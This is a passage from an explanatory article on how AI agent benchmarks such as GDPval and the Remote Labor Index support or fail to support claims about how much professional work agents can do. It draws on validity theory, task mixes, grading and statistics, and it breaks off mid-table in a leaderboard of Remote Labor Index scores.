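# Construct validity of AI agent benchmarks: how the choice of tasks shapes estimates of what agents can do

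## What a benchmark score is evidence of

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or office software. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, correct it and save the result, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Older benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions with short answers. Many agent benchmarks now take their tasks from professional work, and people read the scores as estimates of how much of that work agents can take over.

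In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, and reported that experts rated 47.6% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than the work of human professionals. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure as an example of a growing narrative about what agents can do at work. Concluding that the model could do about half of professional work goes well beyond the score itself. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on where the tasks came from, how the model was set up to do them, and which work counts as professional.

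### Models, scaffolds and elicitation

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory, carries out each action it proposes, and returns the result so that it can propose the next one. Claude Code and OpenHands are scaffolds for programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by up to 11% for the model GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

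The scaffold can also change which model scores highest, though the evidence is mixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models. Reliability ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The low figure is imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a different result from Ndzomga, who compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that the ranking of agents stayed stable while absolute scores became harder to predict. Claims about how much work an agent can do depend on absolute scores, so they apply to the model and scaffold together.

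Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this routinely because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, and several attempts from which the tester picks the best. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

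A score also depends on the agent's token budget. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the cap from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI advises plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

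### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. An anxiety test produces a score, but nobody can check that score by observing a person's anxiety directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct, meaning something people are assumed to have and their test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim about ability that people draw from it.

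Cronbach and Meehl compare construct validity with older ways of defending a test. One is to correlate the score with an outcome the tester cares about, measured at the same time or later. An employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if it predicts job performance. Another is to establish content validity by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. In this case the tester cares about the tested behaviour, which may be "an end in itself" if the test is a sample of the actual work. Construct validity is needed when no outcome or universe of items fully captures what the tester wants to know.

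Much of the appeal of agent benchmarks built from professional tasks is that they look like work samples. If an agent fixes a bug, it has done that piece of work, whatever one thinks software engineering ability is. But people use these benchmarks to make broader claims about "software engineering" or "professional work". There is no agreed list of everything in those categories from which to draw a sample, so these claims still raise the question of construct validity.

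In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. The same benchmark can give good evidence that one agent writes better self-contained reports than another, but poor evidence that either could do half of an analyst's job. Messick named two threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or it may pick up things unrelated to the construct that make the test harder or easier than it should be. For example, a history exam in difficult prose underrates students who know history but read poorly, and a reading test overrates students who already know the passage. Similarly, a broken download link can lower an agent's score, and a published solution that the model saw in training can raise it.

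Messick thought the second threat was especially relevant to realistic simulations, because their context contains clues. Agent benchmarks can contain such clues too. If a task supplies exactly the three files it requires, the agent doesn't have to work out which files matter or find them, though in an office that may be much of the work.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned these ideas into a procedure. He complained that the profession had detailed advice on how to collect each kind of evidence and very little on which kind to collect, so testers could simply pick whatever was convenient. His remedy was to write out every inference between the score and the claim, and then to gather evidence where the argument is weakest. For the claim "this agent can do X% of professional work", the argument runs roughly as follows:

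1. The results that the benchmark marks as successes are real successes, and the tasks require the ability in question. (Auditors of benchmarks call these outcome validity and task validity.)
2. The agent would score about the same on other tasks from the same source.
3. Tasks from that source resemble professional work in general, both in kind and in proportion.
4. At that rate of success, somebody could hand the work over and be better off, after paying for the agent and checking its results.

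Adding more tasks from the same source helps with the second step but not the third. A benchmark with a thousand tasks and a narrow margin of error can still have no bearing on most jobs. NIST, the US standards agency, was still collecting comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks in early 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for supporting validity as "only beginning to emerge".

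### Evidence from content, agreement and prediction

Evidence about content comes from comparing the tasks with the work they stand for. Messick requires tasks to be representative as well as relevant. A benchmark made entirely of real legal research is relevant to lawyers' work but not representative of it, because it leaves out negotiating, calming clients and chasing signatures. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls for tasks that match the distribution of real work in government offices and together cover the whole process, including coordination and administration. It notes that discretionary decisions take up only a small fraction of a public servant's time. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria. This is limited evidence that the tasks are unrealistic,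 because the criteria also required public-sector content and reports on cost and fairness, and the largest gaps were in those areas.

Long tasks make representative sampling harder. Messick described a conflict between examining a complex performance in depth and covering the breadth of a domain. If each project takes a professional a week to complete and an expert a day to grade, a benchmark can include only a few projects, too few to represent an occupation.

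If a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure, its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of that ability (convergent evidence), and less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks of reasoning often agreed with benchmarks of knowledge as closely as with each other. Sharing a scoring format was more strongly associated with agreement than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression on both. Benchmarks graded by a language model agreed especially closely with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

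Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one turn, so their numbers do not carry over directly to agents. The problem probably does, since scores correlate across most of the field. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, lists the reason for these correlations as an open question in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). A general ability may underlie them, or AI companies may be working on every domain at once. Either way, if a new benchmark of professional work ranks models in the same order as the old ones, that is weak evidence that it measures professional work. Matching rankings also don't imply similar scores, since two benchmarks can agree on which agent is best while one gives it 80% and the other 8%.

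The most direct evidence that a benchmark score is valid would be that it predicts an outcome outside the benchmark. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines this for agents as whether the score predicts performance in real deployment. One could check whether clients accept work from higher-scoring agents more often, or whether staff keep delegating work to them. Epoch AI would like to know whether a point on its index translates into real-world impact, perhaps even revenue, but considers the question unsettled.

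Outcomes outside the benchmark, such as revenue and adoption, are also imperfect measures of what an agent can do. They also depend on prices, regulation and habit, and an agent might do a job well in an industry that is not allowed to use it. Cronbach and Meehl give an example from psychology, in which a psychologist checks a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist had rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, so the rating was no better a measure than the test. Cronbach and Meehl did not think such flaws made outside measures useless. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of touch, and later trusted thermometers over touch because the instruments gave more regular results and fitted a theory of heat. Agent benchmarks do not yet have such a theory, so if an agent scores high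 but gets poor results at work, that should count against the interpretation of the score.

### Work that exists, work that fits in a test, and work people would delegate

"X% of professional work" is also ambiguous because the percentage could refer to any of at least three populations of work, which overlap only in part.

The broadest thing a benchmark score could be evidence of is how well an agent can do all the work that exists. For the United States, the best-known description of that work is O\*NET, a database of occupations whose current version contains 18,796 task statements. Hua and colleagues took 12,464 of these, from occupations that need medium to extensive preparation, and sorted them into 18 activities. Analysis accounts for 1,732 statements, administration for 1,517 and the enforcement of rules for 30. As they point out, these counts are not weighted by the labour market,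 so a task that millions of people do every morning can count the same as one that a few specialists do once a year. A benchmark could therefore match the database statement by statement and still misrepresent how people spend their working hours.

A smaller population is the work that someone can turn into a test. Such work needs a written brief, a set of files, a clear end and a result that a grader can judge. One GDPval task puts the agent in the role of a federal grant manager and asks for a tool to assess the risk of applicants. Hua and colleagues note that in a real office such a tool would need formal sign-off and archiving, and would then have to work within the grant review. The test ends before these steps, when the agent submits the file. Hua and colleagues do not consider this an error in the benchmark, which was never presented as covering the later steps, but it means the score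 measures only the quality of the deliverable.

Packaging removes work that depends on colleagues, on unwritten knowledge or on results that arrive months later. The remaining tasks will often be easier for agents. But a packaged task is harder than the original when the brief leaves out things that any employee would know, such as what the manager disliked about the last version.

The last population is the work that people would delegate, meaning that they would hand over the whole task and use the result after reviewing it, without working alongside the agent. Whether they would do so depends only partly on the agent's skill. A manager may keep a task that an agent does well, because the manager is answerable for it or because checking the result takes as long as doing the work. The same manager might hand over a tedious job that no benchmark includes, like keeping a contact list up to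 date for a year. According to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A benchmark of whole tasks therefore measures something different from most current use, though people might delegate more if agents became more reliable.

### How the mix of tasks sets the score

Even with perfect scoring and realistic tasks, the average depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of short document tasks, 50% of medium ones and 5% of long design projects. Its expected score is

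S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where each w is the share of one kind of task (the shares add up to 1) and each p is the agent's success rate on that kind. In general, the score is the sum of weight times success rate.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of short tasks, 50% of medium tasks and 5% of long tasks. If a benchmark has 70% short, 25% medium and 5% long tasks, the agent's score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 76%. With 10% short, 20% medium and 70% long tasks, the same agent scores 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.035, or 22.5%. The benchmark's designer could get any score between 5% and 90% by changing the mix of tasks.

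The mix of tasks can also change which of two agents scores higher. This could happen if a second agent were worse than the first at short tasks (80%), equal at medium ones (50%) and better at long projects (20%).

| Mix of short, medium and long tasks | First agent (90%, 50%, 5%) | Second agent (80%, 50%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 76% | 70% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 22.5% | 32% |

The right mix depends on the claim and on whether tasks or hours are counted. If a short task takes a person one hour, a medium one four hours and a long project forty, then long projects make up 54% of the hours in the mix where they are only 5% of the tasks. Weighted by hours, the first agent's score drops from 76% to about 33%. Both numbers are correct, but 76% is the share of assignments the agent completes, while 33% is the share of working time those assignments represent, which is closer to what people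 mean when they ask how much work agents could take over.

Publishing the success rate for each kind of task lets readers apply their own weights. An average on its own does not.

### Capability ceiling and test ceiling

Some readers of benchmarks care less about an agent's average score than about its capability ceiling, the hardest work it can do at a stated success rate. For the first agent above, the ceiling at a 50% success rate is the medium document task, whatever the mix of tasks. The research organisation METR expresses this kind of ceiling as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

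A benchmark's test ceiling is the level of ability above which its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. *A benchmark is a sensor* models a benchmark as an instrument with a limited range of capability in which better models get visibly better scores. Outside that range, scores barely rise with capability, and noise hides the differences between models. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems are all above the range. Desai and colleagues checked for saturation by measuring the gap between the top model and the median model on each benchmark, and dropped four benchmarks on which the gap was too small to be informative.

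A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. An agent that completes every short document task may be barely able to do them, or it may be capable of much harder work, such as running a department.

An agent that scores zero on a benchmark may still be able to do some of the tasks. If its true success rate on some kind of task is p, the chance that it fails n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n unless n is small. Zero successes in 30 tasks are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. That may be enough for a business that can run the agent many times and easily recognise a good result. By the same calculation, 30 successes in 30 tasks are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% on tasks of the same kind.

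The task mix therefore affects estimates of ceilings as well as averages. A benchmark of 100 tasks with the 70/25/5 mix contains five long projects. An agent with a true success rate of 5% on such projects would fail all five about 77% of the time, yet five failures are also compatible with a true rate as high as 45% (the shortcut 3/n is too crude for so few tasks). Five failures therefore could not distinguish an agent that almost never finishes a long project from one that finishes two in five. With 70 long projects, zero successes would put the upper limit near 4%.

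The 3/n rule assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work in question, so thirty variations on one template are much weaker evidence than thirty separate projects. The calculated limit also applies only to the scaffold and budget used in the test. For example, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into and take over The Last Ones, a computer network simulated by AISI. No model that AISI tested managed it until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. Hundreds of failed attempts with a smaller budget would have pushed the calculated limit close to zero.

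## GDPval: tasks written by professionals

OpenAI built GDPval because the usual evidence about AI's economic effects, such as adoption rates and growth figures, arrives late. Electricity and computers, for example, took years or decades to spread through workplaces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that testing models on professional work can show their economic relevance before companies adopt them widely. The name refers to gross domestic product, which OpenAI also used as the starting point for choosing the tasks.

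### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

OpenAI began with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, finance and health care. Within each industry it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. It had its model GPT-4o label every task that O\*NET lists for each occupation as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations (retail supplied only four), whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

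GDPval's occupations include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. The benchmark excludes physical work, so its nursing tasks cover documents such as care plans but not hands-on care.

OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. Recruits needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. About one applicant in ten was accepted, and pay started at $40 an hour. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the expert produced. The experts drew on their own careers. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some deliverables are existing work products and others are "similarly constructed".

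OpenAI's models first screened every task and flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a request that looked like five minutes of work. These flags were only advice to the writer. Human reviewers then checked each task at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer came from the same occupation as the writer and had to confirm that the task was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided.

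The finished set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the scores come from these 220 public tasks. The median task in the full set takes four hours by the experts' estimates, which range from 15 minutes to 605 hours. The mean is 8.6 hours because a few tasks are very long. The complexity filter therefore removed trivial requests without making every task long. It probably also removed some work that people would happily delegate, since many office requests take only a few minutes.

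OpenAI used wages to choose the occupations but not to weight the results. Five concierge tasks count as much as five software tasks, so a GDPval score does not represent a share of US working hours or wages.

### A stage plot for a touring band

One public task, reproduced in full in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, comes from the work of audio and video technicians. The agent acts as the technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram showing each venue how to set up before the band arrives.

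The prompt describes five musicians. The two main singers wear in-ear monitors, so each of their microphone signals has to go to both the monitors and the venue's mixing desk. They also want to hear their voices through the floor speakers in front of them. The drummer also sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors, and needs a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position that plays both main singers' voices. The guitarist does not sing and wants to hear the guitar. The bass player wants a microphone for talking to the audience and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

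The deliverable is a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. It must show icons for all the amplifiers, microphones, speakers, boxes and drums in their places, and label each musician's equipment. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs go side by side at the top, and the floor speakers are numbered counterclockwise from stage right. The agent can draw the icons itself or find them online. Artificial Analysis lists no input files for this task, and the prompt contains all the facts about the band.

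About two thirds of GDPval tasks come with files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one such task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent is given an Excel sheet of prices, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and must produce another Excel file.

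### Blind comparisons

OpenAI asked experts to compare deliverables because the quality of something like a stage plot can't be checked against an answer key. A grader from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables, including one by the professional who wrote the task. The grader judges whether the agent's deliverable is better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the launch results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

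The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because Grok's occasionally included its name and those from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes. Graders also disagreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each pair of grades as 1 if they matched, 0 if one grader preferred the model and the other the human, and 0.5 if only one called a tie. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected from two graders choosing at random between the two deliverables.

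When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its deliverable better in 23% of cases. They considered about 29% of the losing deliverables bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Work that loses on GDPval is therefore often usable. A win means only that the grader preferred the agent's file to one professional's file, which might itself have had faults.

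Brand and Burnham also question the grading, because OpenAI has published little about how it gets graders to look beyond superficial features and judge as a paying customer would. Presentation clearly had some influence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that, in the launch results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The occupations and kinds of task also differ between formats, so these figures do not isolate the effect of layout. But OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a general prompt that told it, among other things, to check how its files looked. The prompt eliminated black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. It was fair to penalise the squares, since a client would object to them too, but they are weak evidence of whether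 the model could do the underlying analysis.

### Wins, ties and the headline

At launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, with 47.6% wins and ties. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly. In its cost analysis, OpenAI gives a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and 39% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham had reported 74% wins and ties for GPT-5.2 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

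How impressive these numbers look depends on the treatment of ties:

| Way of counting | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 60% | 50% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 67% | 60.5% |
| Wins plus ties | 74% | 71% |
| Wins plus ties expected from an equal of the professional | 57% | 60.5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by ten percentage points if only wins are counted, and by three if ties are included. One could accurately say that GPT-5.2 beat professionals half the time or that it matched or beat them 71% of the time.

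The last row gives a standard of comparison. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did the same tasks, and graders called a tie in a share t of comparisons. The two would split the remaining comparisons evenly, so the second professional's rate of wins plus ties would be

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

With 14% ties, an agent equal to the professionals who wrote the tasks would win or tie 57% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above that, as judged by these graders. It lost the other 26%, but a client might have accepted some of those deliverables, so the score may understate the share of tasks the agent can do. It may also overstate that share, because deliverables are judged against the professional's version, and nobody checks whether that version would have satisfied a client.

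The same arithmetic makes it hard to say when GDPval is saturated. Brand and Burnham considered it the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed, but thought it unclear how high the win rate could go, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. OpenAI describes the measure as having no upper limit. If models start to win nearly every comparison, testers can replace the professionals' work with that of a stronger model. That would keep the scores spread out, but it would remove the comparison with people that makes GDPval interesting.

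### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has dropped the human deliverables in its own version, GDPval-AA. It compares models with each other on the same 220 public tasks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one scaffold for every model, with a command line, web access and up to 250 turns. In OpenAI's launch test, Claude ran through its web app, while OpenAI's models had web search and a code tool. The shared scaffold removes this difference in setup, but it may suit some models better than others.

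Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead of experts. For each comparison, it picks one of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to choose the better of two anonymous deliverables. It converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer its work to the DeepSeek model's in about 82% of comparisons. It led the second-place model by nine points, well within the margin of error. With that lead, a judge would prefer its work to the second-place model's about 51% of the time.

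These ratings can show which agent's files the judges consider better, but not whether any agent is as good as a professional, because no professional takes part. AI judges also have biases. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, but less often on the outputs of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. Choosing judges from three companies reduces this problem, but would not correct for preferences that all three share. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by language models agree unusually closely, which suggests that such shared preferences exist.

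OpenAI's automated grader uses a rubric for each task, and these rubrics can also omit requirements. Hua and colleagues found that the rubric for the federal grant task described earlier has no criterion for whether the tool works for all types of applicant, although the prompt requires this. Experts comparing whole deliverables can notice when a tool doesn't work for some applicants.

### What the prompt gives away

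In the stage-plot task, somebody has already asked the band members what they each want to hear and decided what the venue needs to know. The agent receives this information in one message. It cannot ask the band questions or get a manager's comments on a first draft.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that GDPval's tasks are precisely specified and one-shot, whereas in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, a decision that has already been made when a GDPval task begins. The benchmark also excludes tasks that need much unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

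To test how much the full briefing matters, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is direct evidence that the briefing raises scores, but only for one model, now an old one, on an early version of the task set. A person given the shorter prompt would have asked questions. The experiment didn't allow any, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 did worse because it guessed poorly what the client wanted or because it had no chance to find out.

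GDPval's prompts may be quite realistic as written requests. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions had the clarity and detail they would expect in practice, and under 3% as overspecified. But professionals often receive requests that are not written out this fully, and the review process excluded these by requiring that an outsider could complete each task with only the material provided. The requirement is sensible, since an impossible task measures nothing, but it also means that the agent never has to notice that necessary information is missing.

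The files have a similar effect, because an agent in GDPval gets only the documents it needs. Messick worried about this kind of clue in simulations. Contributors also replaced confidential details with realistic fictional data. Brand and Burnham suspect that this kind of cleaning simplifies the material.

Over half of the tasks depend on research on the live web, which causes two smaller problems. Brand and Burnham found dead links in only two public tasks. About 5% of tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so an agent that attempts them later can look up what happened. Neither problem explains much of the rise in scores so far. Dead links make tasks harder, and hindsight would add only about five points even if it turned every loss on the affected tasks into a win.

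OpenAI made these choices mostly for practical reasons. It could not afford to collect tasks from every industry or occupation, so it started with the largest. Expert grading is expensive, and a fixed request lets graders judge a model's file and a professional's file against the same instructions. OpenAI calls this version an early step and plans more interactive tasks. It also warns against using the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and says they should not inform hiring or firing decisions.

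### What a high score supports

GDPval's cost analysis comes closest to asking whether people would gain from delegating. Suppose an expert gives a task to the model, reviews the result and does the work from scratch if it is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, w the share of results that are good enough and H the time a person needs for the task. On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed under five minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody checks its work. With a w of 39%, however, T is about 360 minutes, and the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have cost the expert time. The break-even point is a w of about 28%.

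With GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and ignoring the model's own time, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 if only wins count as good enough, and about 1.9 if ties count too. Even a perfect score would give only 3.7, because the review would still take 109 minutes. These estimates may be too low, since reviewers get faster with practice and often could have repaired a losing deliverable instead of starting again. They may also be too high, since the formula leaves out the time needed to write the brief, which GDPval supplies, and the harm from serious mistakes. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, for example because they were dangerously wrong or would insult a customer. That is at most about one in fifty of all its deliverables, but in medicine or law one such mistake could cancel the savings from many good deliverables.

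A near-saturated GDPval score would therefore support the fairly strong claim that, when someone has already defined a digital task and gathered the material, professionals would usually judge an agent's deliverable to be at least as good as an experienced professional's. Companies could reasonably expect to delegate much of the drafting, calculating and formatting in such tasks. Brand and Burnham compare this with the effect of coding agents on programming, where people now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. A high score would not show whether an agent can find out what the task should be, get missing information from colleagues, or revise its work after a client changes their mind. It would also be weak evidence about projects that take weeks, since GDPval has few of them and the win rates at launch fell steadily as tasks got longer.

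## The Remote Labor Index: projects freelancers were paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had already finished, most of them for paying clients. GDPval's experts, by contrast, prepared their tasks for the benchmark. The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which graders judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. Scale AI says the aim is to find out whether an AI can "be the freelancer" for a whole project rather than help with parts of it.

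### Buying old work samples

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, sorts jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe how the team posted a job for each of the 43 categories that suited a benchmark and asked the people it hired for samples of earlier work. It recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed 89 jobs on Upwork on average. They supplied 550 projects and received between $15 and $200 for each, or $41 on average. This route yielded 207 projects. The team also bought or commissioned seven unusual ones and got permission to use 33 that it had found online. (These add up to 247, so a few must have dropped out before the final count.)

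Freelancers received the $41 for a copy of old work that had originally sold for a median price of $200. Brand and Burnham worry that low pay gave freelancers little reason to make their tasks realistic. That matters less here than it would for invented tasks, because the deliverable already existed. But freelancers also had to supply the brief and the input files, and someone in a hurry could have left out some of what the client said.

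One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign that took a professional 22 hours. The agent gets a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. It has to produce three bathroom designs, each with a 3D model and at least three rendered views, and six furniture layouts. It then picks one layout and draws plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. It must also redraw the scanned plan as a clean CAD file. All these files show the same rooms, so they have to be consistent.

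### What the filters removed

The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that one person could finish using just the brief and files, without joining a team, talking to the client or using the client's live systems. Graders also had to be able to judge the result immediately in a web viewer. These rules excluded tutoring, project management, customer service, app development and search engine optimisation, which takes time to show results.

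Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards multimedia because its results have to be judged by looking or listening. Its largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues defend this mix by arguing that real freelance work is much less concentrated in software, research and writing than earlier benchmarks are. However, they estimated Upwork's mix by having a language model classify the names of its categories, so a category with few jobs counted as much as one with many. They acknowledge that the jobs lean more towards software than the categories do.

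The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing and related categories, because models could already complete many of those projects and including them would provide little information. That makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the estimate of how much freelance work agents can do. Suppose writing made up a tenth of the projects and agents succeeded on half of it. A score of 2.5% on everything else would then become 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%, overall. Excluding projects that involve clients and colleagues probably raises the estimate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

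### Why the average project is so much longer than the typical one

The median project took 11.5 hours, but the mean was 28.9 hours. The mean price, $633, was more than three times the median. A few very large projects cause these gaps. The longest took 450 hours. The most expensive project cost $22,500, about 16% of the value of the whole set. Without it, the mean price would be roughly $536.

Hours and prices both roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Projects then differ by multiples, so one that takes four times the median is about as common as one that takes a quarter of it. In such a distribution,

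mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For hours, the ratio of about 2.5 gives a σ of about 1.36. Roughly two thirds of the projects would then take between 3 and 45 hours, and the longer half would contain about 91% of all the working time.

The automation rate gives every project equal weight. An agent could reach 50% by completing the shorter half of the projects, which account for less than a tenth of the hours. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the value of the projects each agent completes. Manus, the commercial agent with the best score when the benchmark launched, completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their value ($1,720 out of $143,991). Project length may not have been the obstacle, since success rates in the 2026 results did not fall as projects got longer.

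The freelancers reported the hours and prices, and some prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. Hours are missing for 16% of the projects. Brand and Burnham find the reported hours fairly believable because the hours correlate well with the prices, though a freelancer who had forgotten the hours might have worked them out from the price. The average also matches that of a sample of 275 completed Upwork jobs.

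### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Graders compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which deliverable the agent made. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every criterion and still look unprofessional. The team also told graders to overlook an agent's minor flaws if the professional's version had similar ones.

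Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between graders, but almost every deliverable failed, so chance alone would produce similar agreement. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Their audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that graders had passed, to remove false successes. They also rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. That result is still compatible with wrong rejections in up to 5.8% of comparisons, more than twice the share of projects that Manus completed. The first scores were certainly low, but graders could have missed as many successes as they found.

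Many failures were basic. In about 400 evaluations, graders found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In one jewellery project described by Scale AI, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. It ignored the picture of the ring and submitted two newly generated images that did not match each other. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts.

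### From 6 projects to 38

The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives scores as percentages. Scale Labs says that the scores come from the 230 private projects, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240, which is the total used in this table of selected results.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
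| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 | OpenHands |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Its own product |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Improved in-house scaffold |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
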